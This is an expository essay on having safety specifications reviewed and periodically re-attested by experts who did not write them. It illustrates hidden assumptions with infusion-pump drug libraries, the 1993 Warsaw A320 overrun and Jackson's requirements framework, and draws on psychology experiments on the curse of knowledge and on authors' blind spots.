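# Periodic review of safety specifications by experts who did not write them

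## What it means to re-attest a safety specification

A safety specification is a written statement of what a system must and must not do to be safe, and of the conditions under which this holds. Engineers write such specifications for railway signals, aircraft software, chemical plants and medical devices, and AI developers have begun to write comparable documents about their models. The people who write a specification usually know the system best, but they also leave some assumptions unstated because, after years of working with the system, they hardly notice them. Some organisations therefore ask experts who did not write the specification to examine it and sign a judgement on it, and to do so again after a set time or when something important has changed.

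An attestation is a signed judgement in which a named person or body declares that they have examined the safety specification and find it sound. A re-attestation repeats this at a set interval or after a set event, and replaces the earlier attestation. A non-author reviewer has relevant expertise but took no part in writing the specification. Their main job is to find hidden assumptions, which are conditions that the specification depends on but does not state, and that the people concerned are unaware of.

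"Non-author re-attestation" is not an established term, but engineers practise parts of the idea under other names. British defence and railway projects use independent safety assessment, in which an outside expert gives an opinion on whether a system is safe. NASA uses independent verification and validation, in which a separate contractor analyses the developer's work as it proceeds. Operators of chemical plants revalidate their hazard analyses, and AI developers speak of external review. These practices differ in how independent the reviewer must be of the author and in whether anyone signs a document.

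A reviewer can also become an author of the specification. In *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments*, Froome (2005) describes a classic problem on British defence projects, in which a contractor asks the independent safety auditor to revise the passages the auditor found unsatisfactory. Froome argues that the auditor should decline, since revising them would make him part owner of the argument he has to judge. NASA's outside analysts follow a similar rule. They often build their own formal model of a developer's specification, but according to Easterbrook (1996), in *The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes*, they never give it to the developers to use in place of the original. The risk of becoming an author presumably grows with each review, because by the third or fourth round much of the text may consist of answers to the same reviewer's comments.

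### The dose limits of an infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate the nurse sets. A "smart" pump also holds a drug library, a table of dosing limits that the hospital itself fills in, and warns the nurse when an entry falls outside those limits (Grissinger, 2010, *'Smart Pumps' Are Not Smart On Their Own*). The nurse can override a soft limit but not a hard one.

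In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022) set soft upper limits for the neonatal intensive care unit of Helsinki University Hospital by multiplying each drug's highest usual dose by 1.1. Full-term newborns there usually get at most 2 micrograms of the opioid fentanyl per kilogram of body weight per hour, so the pump must alert the nurse above 2.2. This rule is a small safety specification, and it protects a baby only if someone has entered the baby's weight correctly, the nurse has picked the right drug and concentration from the list, and nurses still pay attention to alerts.

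A specialist who did not set the library's limits would attest it by going through them and signing. Someone would re-attest it by doing this again the next year, or when the pharmacy changes a concentration. NursingCenter's *Medication Safety* (2022), a summary of guidelines from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, comes close to this in its advice for American hospitals. It recommends that an interdisciplinary team update the library at least quarterly and that hospitals require an independent double check of every entry and change before it goes live. The stated purpose of the double check is to ensure that the library matches the electronic health record and the right care areas, which is narrower than checking whether the limits are right.

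One of the unwritten conditions failed at Vidant Health, a ten-hospital system in the south-eastern United States. *Unintended Consequences of Smart Pumps*, by Wynn, Reida and Herman, who were officers of that system, describes what happened. In August 2011 pharmacy staff changed the concentrations of five drugs in the library and sent the new version wirelessly to the pumps. The library held separate entries for anaesthetists, and the programmers missed the extra step in the editing software that hid these from nurses. They had no checklist for it and made such updates so seldom that they were unlikely to remember. The pharmacy's programmer had no training on the pump itself and wrongly assumed that nurses saw the same view as the editing software showed. After the update, the anaesthetic entries appeared at the top of the nurses' list at the system's academic medical centre.

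Two months later an intensive care nurse unknowingly selected one of those entries for a patient on a ventilator. Her unit always programmed fentanyl in micrograms per hour, but this entry was in micrograms per *kilogram* per hour, so the same number meant a dose many times larger. The patient's blood pressure and heart rate dropped. The nurse found the error and stopped the pump, and the patient recovered quickly. This is one case, told in hindsight by the organisation where it happened, and it doesn't show how common such cases are, but it does show what a hidden assumption can look like. The problem was what somebody believed about another person's screen, and that belief would not have been written anywhere in the library.

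### Verification and validation

Whether testing would have caught the fault depends on where the tests come from. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification captures what people need from the system. Easterbrook describes verification as relatively objective, because a precise enough document leaves little room for judgement, but says validation can be "extremely subjective".

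Suppose a tester derives every test from the specification. For each situation *x*, she compares the system's actual behaviour P(*x*) with the required behaviour S(*x*), and the test fails only if they differ. She doesn't check either against what the patient needs, N(*x*). If S(*x*) is wrong and the system matches it, the test passes, and so will more tests of the same kind. For example, if a pharmacist types 22 into the library instead of 2.2, a tester who works from the library will check that the pump stays silent at 21 and gives an alert at 23, and both tests will pass.

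One sort of fault does come to light this way. If a specification demands two different actions in the same situation, S(*x*) has no single value and the tester cannot write the test. Easterbrook gives an example from a section of the Space Station requirements on how software should recover from errors on the main communications bus. The outside analysts could hardly interpret the long English sentences, so they turned them into tables and then into a formal model, and ran a tool over it. The tool found combinations of conditions for which the document called for more than one recovery action, because the document did not say that the software had to run its checks in the order in which the requirements appeared. The analysts found this by logic, without asking what the station needed. The next step, validation proper, was to compare the requirements with an analysis of how the bus could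 fail, but the analysts put it off when they learned that the developers were substantially rewriting the section.

Logical analysis cannot find the error in a specification that is consistent but wrong. Ladkin and Sieker (2014), in *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements*, reproduce an example by the software engineer Michael Jackson, in which a zoo turnstile admits a visitor for two coins. A developer expects the repeated sequence coin, coin, pass, and could write software that enforces it. Then a schoolteacher arrives with twenty children and puts in forty coins as fast as she can while the children go through. Every test based on the expected sequence would have passed. A checklist cannot guarantee that a reviewer will think of this case either. Ladkin and Sieker conclude that reviewers can only check a specification for completeness relative to chosen criteria. Whoever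 chooses those criteria may share the specification author's assumptions about how visitors behave.

Tests drawn from outside the specification can do better. Kuitunen and colleagues based theirs largely on medication errors reported by staff of the Helsinki unit, and programmed pumps with those errors. All 32 tenfold errors set off an alert, but only 70 of 96 did when twofold and fivefold errors were included. When the researchers entered the rate meant for one drug on the pump for another, only 24 of 98 mix-ups caused an alert. In the other 74, the wrong dose was below the limit, so the pumps were working as the library required. For example, a one-kilogram baby on the lowest usual dose of fentanyl gets 0.1 millilitres an hour of the weaker solution. A nurse who entered 0.3, a normal rate for the blood-pressure drug norepinephrine, would triple the dose and see no warning. The tests revealed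 this gap because they came from the ward, but the study is not evidence for non-author review, since the researchers had set the limits themselves.

Conversely, an outsider may do only verification. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, describes manual code review on a page about pump software. In such a review, one team of engineers goes through software that a different team developed. The reviewers check whether the code is correct, but they may not question the dose limits. Re-attestation of a safety specification has to include validation, which asks whether the specification itself is right. No test can settle that completely, which is one reason to ask for a signed judgement.

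### Safety cases and defeaters

Many of the documents that outside experts review are safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The FDA, in its guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), recommends that manufacturers submit a safety case for each new pump, made up of claims, evidence, and arguments that link the evidence to the claims. For the drug library, a claim might be that it protects patients from tenfold overdoses. The evidence might be the 32 alerts in 32 trials, and the argument might be that a nurse who sees an alert will stop and correct the entry.

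A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case. Wynn and colleagues report that nurses at Vidant frequently overrode alerts because drug concentrations in the pumps did not match those in the electronic record and many alerts were meaningless. This does not affect the evidence from the 32 trials, but it means reviewers can no longer assume that an alert leads to a correction. The FDA guidance lists the same problem among its examples of hazards, describing users who have to work around the limits so often that they stop paying attention to them.

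According to Froome, the top-level argument of a safety case usually has four parts: the safety requirements correctly capture what "safe" means, the system meets them, the people who run and maintain the system will keep it safe over its lifetime, and the case's assumptions are valid. Testing against the specification mainly shows whether the system meets its requirements. A reviewer who attests the specification itself has to judge whether the requirements capture what "safe" means and whether the assumptions are valid. In the British defence projects that Froome describes, the auditor's judgement on these points is only an opinion, and the project leader may overrule it.

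### Three claims, and the evidence each would need

The argument for non-author re-attestation combines three claims, any of which could fail on its own.

One argument for outside review is that authors miss certain assumptions in their own work. To test this, researchers need known faults, either planted or exposed by later events, and a record of what the authors found when they checked. They also need other readers to check the same document, since a high miss rate among authors may only mean that the faults were hard to find. Accidents provide vivid examples but a skewed sample, because nobody counts the assumptions that an author noticed in time and wrote down. Authors may also leave an assumption unstated even though they are aware of it. The Space Station developers may have known that the order of the checks mattered and thought it too obvious to mention. In that case, a better template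 might have worked as well as an outside reviewer.

Claims that non-authors find what authors miss should be tested against an author who spends the same extra hours on a second look, because any additional effort is likely to turn something up. Easterbrook mentions a few quantitative studies in which independent review appeared to pay for itself several times over by detecting problems early, but adds that they were "fraught with methodological difficulties". Even a sound count of the problems that outsiders report cannot be used to tell how many the authors would have caught anyway. The choice of outsider also matters. At Vidant, a second pharmacist with the same editing software would probably have made the same assumption about the nurses' screen. This would have been a correlated miss, a fault that author and reviewer both overlook because they share a blind spot. A nurse with the update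 on a test pump would have had the misplaced entries in front of her. But using a device is not the same as reviewing it. Nurses across the medical centre had those entries in front of them for two months, and nobody noticed the problem until an overdose drew attention to it.

The remaining claim is that repeating the review finds more faults because the world or the system has changed. Evidence for this would be dated findings from a series of reviews that record whether each fault already existed when the specification was last signed. Only faults that arose after that signature would support repeating the review. The earlier reviewer missed any older faults, and adding a second reviewer to the first review might have caught them just as well.

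Vidant's library update led to harm within two months. A yearly review on an arbitrary date would have had a one-in-six chance of falling in that period, and a quarterly review a two-in-three chance. A review triggered by every update would have come in time, though the reviewer would still have had to spot the problem. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems that Ladkin and Sieker discuss, also ties review to change. It requires developers to carry out a further hazard analysis whenever later decisions may change the basis of earlier ones. But the hospital's upkeep of its pumps had also been getting worse for years. The nurse who managed the project with the pharmacy left the post in 2007, no nurse expert took over, and overriding alerts became normal. Unless someone had listed staff changes as a trigger, only a review on a fixed date would have prompted anyone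 to look.

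## The kinds of assumption a specification can hide

The unwritten condition at Vidant was about a nurse's screen, but in other systems it may be about the weather, the units another program uses or the habits of drivers. In the 1990s, Michael Jackson, who devised the turnstile example, and the computer scientist Pamela Zave worked out how such conditions relate to a specification. Zave considers their paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997) the mature version of their account.

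### What has to be true of the world

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three kinds of statement. A requirement R describes what people want to be true in the world, for example that a lift stops level with the floor. A specification S describes what the machine must do at its boundary with the world, where it can only read sensors and operate switches. The remaining statements describe how the world behaves whatever the machine does. Jackson calls them E, for environment, but many engineers write W, for world. The three fit together if

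W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "entails". Anyone who accepts W and S can deduce R by logic alone, without knowing anything more about the world.

In Jackson's lift, the sensor at each floor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off. If S requires the machine to switch off the motor as soon as the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brake wears and the car travels 10 inches instead, it stops 1.75 inches too high. The machine has still done exactly what S requires and would pass any test against S, because the false statement, that the car travels 8 inches, is in W.

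A safety specification usually states how the system must behave (S) and some of the relevant facts about the world (W). If the safety requirement (R) follows from these only once someone adds another fact about the world, the specification depends on that fact. The fact is a hidden assumption if the people concerned are also unaware of it. A reviewer could look for such assumptions by trying to derive R from the document and noting each fact she has to add. But she may add one without noticing, especially if she has the same training as the author.

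Nobody can write down all of W, the assumptions about the environment, because, as Jackson points out, a general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Ladkin and Sieker quote his advice to use the customer's responsibilities to decide where to stop. If the customer is the zoo's admissions manager, the analysis must cover visitors, because he is responsible for how they get in, but it can leave out the lions' cages, because he has no authority over them.

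This advice keeps the work manageable, but following it can leave out things that matter. *From Worlds to Machines*, by van Lamsweerde, describes a car that should release its handbrake when the driver wants to start. The controller cannot detect what the driver wants, so it releases the brake when the engine speeds up. This works if the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. But on a hot day, the air conditioning also makes the engine speed up, and the brake comes off. An analyst who kept to the subject would probably have left out air conditioning, because it seems to have nothing to do with handbrakes.

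Van Lamsweerde recommends that the analyst look for such cases by supposing that each assumption is false and searching for circumstances that would make it so. Domain experts then judge how likely and how serious these circumstances are. Somebody has to state the assumption first, and trying to derive R can help with that.

### The Lufthansa landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. One of the pilots and a passenger died. An A320 slows down after landing with spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift), thrust reversers on the engines, and wheel brakes. Spoilers and reversers would be dangerous if they deployed fully in flight, so the aircraft's computers have to determine whether it is on the ground. They have no direct way to sense this, and in 1993 they relied on signals from the landing gear:

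- The spoilers opened if the shock-absorbing struts on both main legs were compressed, or if the wheels on both legs turned faster than 72 knots. It took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms to compress one strut, so the two together needed about a fifth of the 59 tonnes that the aircraft weighed.
- The reversers worked only if both struts were compressed.
- The brakes, in their normal mode, worked once the wheels on both legs turned at more than 0.8 times a reference speed that the brake computer calculated. The investigators' narrative of the landing gives 72 knots for the brakes too, which doesn't match their description of the system.

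The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers. In Jackson's terms, the requirement R was that these devices should work on the runway and stay locked in flight, and the specification S was the set of conditions above. R follows from S only if W, the assumptions about the world, includes something like "soon after an aircraft touches the runway, both struts are compressed".

That statement was false for nine seconds. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the tower had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. They flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as their manual advised, so the wings still carried much of the weight at touchdown. They were also banking to the right against a crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the runway, but the left strut did not register the landing until 1,525 metres, with 1,275 metres of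 runway left. The spoilers and reversers started to work only then, and the brakes about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the end.

Van Lamsweerde, following Jackson, suggests that the accident might have resulted from a different false assumption, that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving on the runway. On a wet runway the tyres can slide on a film of water, so the wheels turn too slowly or not at all. This explains only part of the accident, because the reversers did not depend on wheel speed. Even on a dry runway they would have stayed locked until the left strut was compressed. At least two assumptions seem to have failed, one about wheel rotation and one about weight on the landing gear.

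It isn't clear that either was hidden from the designers. They may have known that a light touchdown could delay the spoilers and reversers, and accepted this to keep the devices locked in flight. The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause, and the design as a factor in the crew's actions. The crew landed with a tailwind of about 18 knots, although the manual set a limit of 10, and they could still have broken off the landing. The tailwind limit was a written assumption, and it also failed.

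### Five perspectives on hidden assumptions

*Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems* (Harel, Aßmann and colleagues, 2023) proposes five perspectives for finding hidden assumptions. It illustrates them with examples but does not count real failures, so it doesn't show which kinds of assumption are common. One assumption can also appear under several perspectives.

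Some assumptions come from the subject matter. If engineers describe road lanes to a self-driving car without giving their widths, they imply that the car should behave the same way in wide and narrow lanes.

Hidden assumptions differ in who is unaware of them. An assumption may be undocumented but known to everyone. It may be stated somewhere that some people cannot see, such as in program code that the customer never reads. Or it may be unknown to everybody involved. A reviewer can uncover an assumption that somebody knows by asking the right person, but if nobody on the project knows it, that knowledge has to come from outside.

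**The structure of a specification** can hide assumptions. A traffic simulation might divide objects into road users and stationary obstacles, but Harel and colleagues point out that a house can be both, when someone moves it on a truck. State diagrams can also mislead, because they show each change of state as a single step. If we read the A320's logic this way, it had one state for in the air and one for on the ground, but none for an aircraft with one landing gear leg firmly down and the other barely touching.

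**The language.** Suppose a specification contains the rules "after event E, do A" and "after event E, do B" but doesn't give the order of A and B. The language may have a convention for this, such as following the order of the rules in the file, but readers may not know it. The Space Station requirements in the previous section had a similar gap. Ladkin and Sieker cite another example, found by Harel in the requirements for a chemical plant. Three widely separated passages dealt with the same temperature warning. One required a message to the operator at every HOT signal, another mentioned only signals above 60 degrees, and the third took into account whether an operator was on site.

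Using a fixed number in program code means assuming that the number is right and, less obviously, that it suits every case and never needs to change. For example, a reviewer of the Helsinki drug library might ask whether its factor of 1.1 should be 1.2, but not think to ask whether a single factor suits every drug.

The evidence is better for the language perspective than for the others, because specialists can translate a text into formal logic and see what goes wrong. Ladkin and Sieker cite a study in which Miller and colleagues did this with the English requirements for part of an aircraft's flight guidance system. Miller's team had expected the requirements to be complete and consistent, but ended up changing virtually all of them. *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* formalises the crew manual's description of the A320's brakes, which helped Ladkin identify ambiguities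 and gaps. Neither case shows that a specialist in formal logic would have thought of water on the runway.

Harel and colleagues also write that experts who look at a diagram may concentrate on whether its contents are correct and fail to notice that a whole aspect is absent, because nothing in the diagram reminds them of it. The Warsaw crew's manual had a similar omission. It included an instruction to add speed in windshear, corrections to the landing distance for ice, air pressure and automatic landings, and a warning that excessive touchdown speed could lengthen the landing roll by about 25 percent. But it had no method for calculating the landing distance at the higher speed, which the investigators considered much more important than the other factors. A reviewer could have confirmed that every correction in the manual was right without noticing that this one was missing.

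This weakness is plausible, but Harel and colleagues argue for it from general considerations and do not test it on reviewers. Their remedy is to generate questions from the document's structure, for example by taking every pair of things it mentions and asking whether they have a relationship that nobody specified. They admit that this may be unmanageable for large systems. With 200 items there are 19,900 pairs, so tools would have to sample them. The team tried out some building blocks for such tools with ChatGPT. More simply, a reviewer could list what she expects the document to cover before she opens it.

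A reviewer need not report every unstated assumption she finds. Harel and colleagues note that such assumptions often keep a design simple and cheap, and that discussing them takes time. A cheap gadget that fails in bright sunlight may need only a warning on the box.

### Interfaces, operators and time

Some assumptions deserve separate attention because they fall outside what any single reviewer checks. Harel and colleagues attribute the 1999 loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter to a false assumption that interacting software components used the same units of measurement. Suppose one program reports a force in pounds and another reads the figure as newtons. Each program may match its own specification, yet every value is wrong by a factor of about 4.4. Neither specification states that both programs use the same unit, so two reviewers who each examined one specification could both sign off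 in good faith. The overdose at Vidant also came from a confusion of units.

Documents from different organisations can disagree. Lufthansa's manual allowed A320 pilots to add up to 20 knots in windshear, while Airbus's allowed 15.

Van Lamsweerde calls assumptions about what people will do "expectations". The machine cannot enforce them, so an organisation may have to write procedures and train people to follow them. Boeing's assumptions about how fast pilots would respond to a fault on the 737 MAX were expectations. Jackson's remedy in the turnstile case was to include the visitors in the problem diagram, so that the developer had to describe how they might behave. Jackson warns that many developers might otherwise sometimes forget the visitors.

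Some assumptions are true when the specification is written but become false later. The year-2000 problem arose because programmers had assumed that two digits were enough to identify a year. In 1991 a Patriot missile defence system fatally failed to intercept an incoming missile because small errors in its clock had built up. Harel and colleagues suggest that, in hindsight, the design assumed that operators would restart the system often, or that missiles would be slower. Reuse can also make an assumption false, as when engineers carried software over from the Ariane 4 rocket to the faster Ariane 5.

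Assumptions can also become hidden while the document stays the same. Something too obvious to write down at the start of a project may be unknown to everyone working on it a few years later, when the people who knew it have moved on.

Jackson adds that W has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is in use, and that the machine may change people's habits and skills in ways that are hard to predict. At Vidant, for instance, nurses got used to overriding alerts. Some of W is therefore a forecast when a reviewer first attests a specification. At re-attestation she can compare the forecast with what people do. This seems a good reason to repeat a review even if nobody has modified the system, provided the assumptions are on record or she can work them out.

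### Requirements errors in spacecraft and engine software

Famous accidents don't show how often each kind of assumption causes trouble. Robyn Lutz's 1993 study looked more systematically at software errors found during testing of NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She found that the safety-related errors most often came from differences between the written requirements and what the system needed to work, and from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft. This fits Jackson's account, in which the dangerous gap is between a specification and the world. But such a misunderstanding doesn't always mean that an assumption was hidden, since an engineer can also misread a document that states everything clearly.

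Atherton's MIT master's thesis, *System Theoretic Framework for Assuring Safety and Dependability* (2005), examines several incidents at an aircraft engine manufacturer. In one, the two computer channels that controlled an engine powered up at different times during a start. They called for maximum fuel flow, and a brief fireball appeared at the back of the engine. The pilots commanded a shutdown, but the fuel valve failed to close. This happened during tests on the aircraft, and the company corrected the fault before certification. But the software had already been through verification, requirements validation and ground tests on an engine.

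Engineers later found about seven requirements errors in the affected part of the software. Only two were new in that version. The other five or so were already in the previous version, and other factors had masked most of them. If someone had attested the previous version, they would have missed those five, so most of the errors point to a weak earlier review rather than to later changes. The pilots had also used the system in a way the designers had not foreseen, so nobody had tested that use.

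Atherton found that the company kept its assumptions in separate documents from its specifications and that its processes put too little emphasis on identifying them. An outside reviewer given only the specification would not have seen even the assumptions the company had recorded. He concluded that fuller completeness checks, and specifications that include their assumptions, could have caught the common problems. This is a judgement in hindsight about selected incidents at one company. His supervisor, Nancy Leveson, had developed some of the methods he recommends.

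### Which reviewer might notice what

Jackson considers it vital to check descriptions of the environment with domain experts. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of published research, likewise describes validation as highly dependent on domain knowledge. Neither point settles which expert an organisation should choose for each kind of assumption. Most of the pairings below are inferences from the examples in this section.

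| Kind of assumption | Example | Reviewer most likely to notice it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the domain | Wheels turn when an aircraft moves on the runway | Someone who knows the operating conditions, such as a pilot who often lands in heavy rain | Inference, in line with *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* |
| Known only to some people | Nurses see the same list as the pharmacist | Someone from the group whose work the author has to imagine | Inference from one case (Vidant) |
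| In the structure | Nothing is both a road user and an obstacle | A modelling specialist together with a domain expert | Inference |
| In the language | The order of two actions is obvious | A specialist in formal specification | Case studies by Easterbrook and Ladkin |
| In the code | One safety margin suits every drug | A programmer from another team, with a user of the system | Inference |
| A whole aspect is absent | No method for landing distance at higher speed | An expert who lists the expected topics before reading | Inference from an argument by Harel and colleagues |
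| About interfaces and units | Both programs use the same unit | An engineer who works on the other side of the interface | Inference |
| About operators | Pilots will start the engine in the expected way | An experienced operator or trainer | Inference; in Atherton's case pilots exposed the assumption by using the system, without reviewing any document |
| About time | Operators restart the system often | Someone with recent operating experience and a dated list of assumptions | Inference |

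## Experiments on what authors miss in their own work

Psychologists and economists have studied several reasons why authors might not find their own hidden assumptions by looking harder. If they could, choosing the right outside reviewer would matter little. In the experiments, people guessed company earnings, tapped out tunes, proofread essays, solved chess problems and judged short arguments. None of the experiments used safety specifications, so applying the results to an engineer who checks a long technical document is an inference. The experiments on reviewers of requirements documents in the next section come closer to that situation.

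### Knowledge that authors cannot set aside

Someone who writes a specification has to guess what its readers will not know. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) tested whether people can make this kind of guess when money depends on it. In the experiment, 51 business students read reports on eight real but little-known companies and predicted each company's earnings per share for 1980. Other students then read the same reports along with the actual 1980 earnings, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. They should have ignored the actual figure, but it pulled their guesses towards it, an effect the paper calls the "curse of knowledge".

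The size of the bias is

*w* = (*G* − *U*) / (*A* − *U*)

where *G* is the guess of someone who knows the answer, *U* is the average prediction of those who don't, and *A* is the actual figure. If *w* is 0, the person has set the answer aside completely. If *w* is 1, she behaves as if everyone knew it. Suppose the first group predicted $3.46 and the company earned $3.66. A guess of $3.56 then gives a *w* of 0.5.

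The company Diamond Shamrock earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. Its report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced earnings by about 30 cents a share in 1979 and should reduce them by less the next year. Camerer and his co-authors suggest that this remark stands out to someone who knows the 1980 figure, because it explains the rise, and that she therefore expects any reader to have used it. In a specification, a caveat on page 40 may similarly seem prominent to the author because she remembers the failure that prompted it, while a new reader passes over it.

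The bias persisted when students were paid for accuracy and given feedback. Thirty-two MBA students earned a dollar for each guess within 10 percent of the right answer. Thirteen of them also learned the right answer after every guess, but they did no better than the rest. Since every student could earn money, the experiment shows that payment does not remove the bias, but it does not show whether payment reduces it. Eighteen students at another university traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, and their guesses after trading showed about half as much bias, though the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The bias may have been lower partly because the less biased traders had a rough idea that they were less biased and traded slightly more often. A team of authors might benefit in the same way if its less biased members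 spoke up more.

The comparison most relevant to outside review involved 31 students who had not seen the 1980 earnings. Their guesses about the first group showed no systematic bias, so knowing less was an advantage, at least for this task.

In a better-known experiment, Newton (1990) asked people to tap the rhythm of a popular tune and estimate whether a listener would recognise it. According to Temple Law's *Brain Lessons*, listeners identified 3 of 120 tunes, while the tappers had predicted 50 percent. The tappers could hear the melody in their heads, but the listeners heard only knocking. Part of the gap may be ordinary overconfidence, which can also occur in tasks that involve no private knowledge. The earnings experiment is stronger evidence because it included people who did not know the answer.

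In a 1999 paper, Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would take to do a complex task, and the most experienced underestimated the time most. In a second study she varied the experience herself, so the result doesn't just reflect the kind of person who becomes an expert. Techniques meant to correct the underestimate didn't help the experts much. Hinds suggested that people with intermediate expertise may predict best. If so, an organisation checking whether new operators will understand a procedure might do better to ask someone two years into the job than its leading authority.

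Tullis and Feder (2023), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, call the bias widespread and robust. In their four experiments, people studied trivia questions and estimated how many novices would know the answers. Telling people to consider someone else's point of view may not help. Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues (2020) drew readers' attention to another person's perspective, before the task in one experiment and during it in another, and neither reduced the tendency to project their own knowledge. However, FORRT's *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a 2007 experiment by Birch and Bloom, and it failed. That experiment tested how adults reason about someone with a false belief, so the failed replication is little evidence against the earnings result, but the strength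 of the bias may depend on the task.

The curse of knowledge could explain why authors leave out things they know, such as the order of the checks in the Space Station requirements. The pharmacy programmer at Vidant made a similar mistake when he assumed that nurses saw what he saw. But the curse of knowledge cannot explain an assumption that nobody on a project has thought of, such as that only the driver makes a car's engine speed up.

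### Reading what one meant to write

Many writers feel that they overlook slips in their own text because they read what they meant to write. In 1993, psychologists tested this by having students write about student life for half an hour and, 20 minutes later, proofread their own essay or another student's. The students were worse at finding errors, such as "student like" for "student life", in their own essays.

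Students who had first read a correct version of someone else's essay found more errors in it than students who had not read it before, so familiarity alone did not make errors harder to find. In a second experiment, the researchers waited two weeks between writing and proofreading. They concluded that writers probably did worse because they knew their text extremely well, and that having written it had no separate effect.

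In some later experiments, writers did better on their own text than on other people's. In one, published in 2009, a computer program replaced small function words in passages that the participants or other people had written. The replacements were real words, so a spell-checker would probably have missed them. Participants detected these errors more easily in their own passages, presumably because they noticed words they would not have written. *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?* describes an experiment in which 36 people searched for a target letter in an essay of their own and in a stranger's, and missed fewer letters in their own.

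These results are weaker evidence than they seem that authors can find their own mistakes. Searching for a letter doesn't require noticing that something is wrong. In the 2009 experiment, a computer introduced the errors, so they conflicted with what the writer remembered, whereas an author's own false assumption fits with everything else she had in mind. An author is probably good at noticing changes someone else has made to her specification, but less good at noticing her own mistakes in it.

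All of this concerns surface errors, which are usually the least serious problems in a specification but can still matter. A pharmacist who typed 22 instead of 2.2 into a drug library might reread the line and see 2.2, the number she intended.

The experiments are also relevant to whether the same reviewer should return each year. A returning reviewer is a bit like the students who had read a correct version first, and may quickly spot a passage that has changed for the worse, provided the earlier version was right.

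### A first solution that hides a better one

A specification records its author's solution to a problem, such as how an aircraft's computers can tell that it has landed. An author who has one solution that works may find it hard to see another. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) studied this by asking expert chess players to find the quickest way to force checkmate. The players could do it with a well-known sequence of five moves or a less familiar one of three.

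Players who had found the familiar sequence said that they were looking for a quicker one, but an eye tracker showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. In a nearly identical position where the familiar sequence didn't work, experts could find the shorter one, so it was not beyond their ability.

The same three researchers measured the size of the effect in a companion paper, *Inflexibility of experts*. When a familiar solution was available, experts performed about as well as players three standard deviations weaker normally would. But the familiar solution affected stronger players less, which counts against the idea that more expertise makes people less flexible. An organisation that replaces a very good author with a mediocre outsider could lose more than it gains.

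A chess player can see everything she needs on the board, but a specification often omits the fact that would overturn it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people search for alternatives than about the effects of missing knowledge. It does show that a person can sincerely believe she has searched when she has hardly looked beyond her first idea. An author who signs a statement that she has checked her own work for other possibilities may be in this position. So may a reviewer who starts by reading the author's solution, since she then has the same first idea. It would be safer for her to sketch her own solution before she opens the document.

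### Judging one's own arguments

People may also apply a lower standard to reasoning they think is their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested this in *The selective laziness of reasoning* (2016). Participants solved short logic problems and gave a reason for each answer. In one problem, a shop sells apples among other fruit, and none of the apples are organic. The only conclusion that follows about the shop's fruit is that some of it isn't organic. Participants then judged answers and arguments that supposedly came from other people, though one of these was their own.

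Among participants who didn't notice the trick, 56 percent in one experiment and 58 percent in the other rejected their own argument. Some of these rejections could be inconsistency, since people who guess may answer differently the second time. But participants rejected their arguments more often when the original answer was wrong than when it was right, so they were also judging better.

The participants knew no more when they judged the argument than when they wrote it, but they believed it was someone else's. If this carries over to engineering, a second reader could notice problems the author missed, even if she has the same training. The result applies more directly to safety cases, which consist of arguments, than to lists of limits and conditions. The puzzles also took only a minute or two, and an engineer who has spent a year on an argument has probably examined it more closely than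 the participants examined theirs.

Experts can also overestimate how well they understand something. *The Curse of Expertise* reports a series of experiments on how well people judge their own ability to explain things. Expertise raised people's confidence, but they were surprised by the gaps in their understanding when they had to give a full explanation. More educated people judged themselves accurately on generally familiar topics but overestimated their understanding of topics related to their college major. This gives authors a reason to write out in full how the safety requirement follows from the specification and the facts about the world, instead of relying on a feeling that it does.

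Outside experts presumably overestimate themselves in the same way. Larrick and Feiler warn in *Expertise in Decision Making* against identifying experts only by how well they reason, because an astrologer can reason coherently and still predict nothing. By that standard, a reviewer's best credential would be a record of finding faults in earlier documents.

### Blindness and motive

In all these experiments, people tried to do well and fell short. People who write real specifications may also have reasons not to look for mistakes. A release may be due soon, a late discovery may hurt someone's career, and few people enjoy learning that their design rests on a mistake. Even an honest author who hopes she is finished may stop after one pass.

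An author who cannot see an assumption needs a reviewer who knows different things. At Vidant, that reviewer could have been a nurse with a test pump, and her working for the same hospital as the pharmacist would have made little difference. Putting more pressure on the author would probably not help much, since the students who guessed earnings stayed biased even though they were paid for accuracy.

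An author with reasons not to look for faults needs a reviewer who doesn't share those reasons. A nurse who has the same manager and deadline as the author may keep quiet about a problem she sees. The organisation could choose a reviewer whose pay and promotion don't depend on the release, or it could give authors more time and reward them for reporting faults. Hiring an outside consultant doesn't automatically solve this, because a consultant who hopes for another contract also has something to lose.

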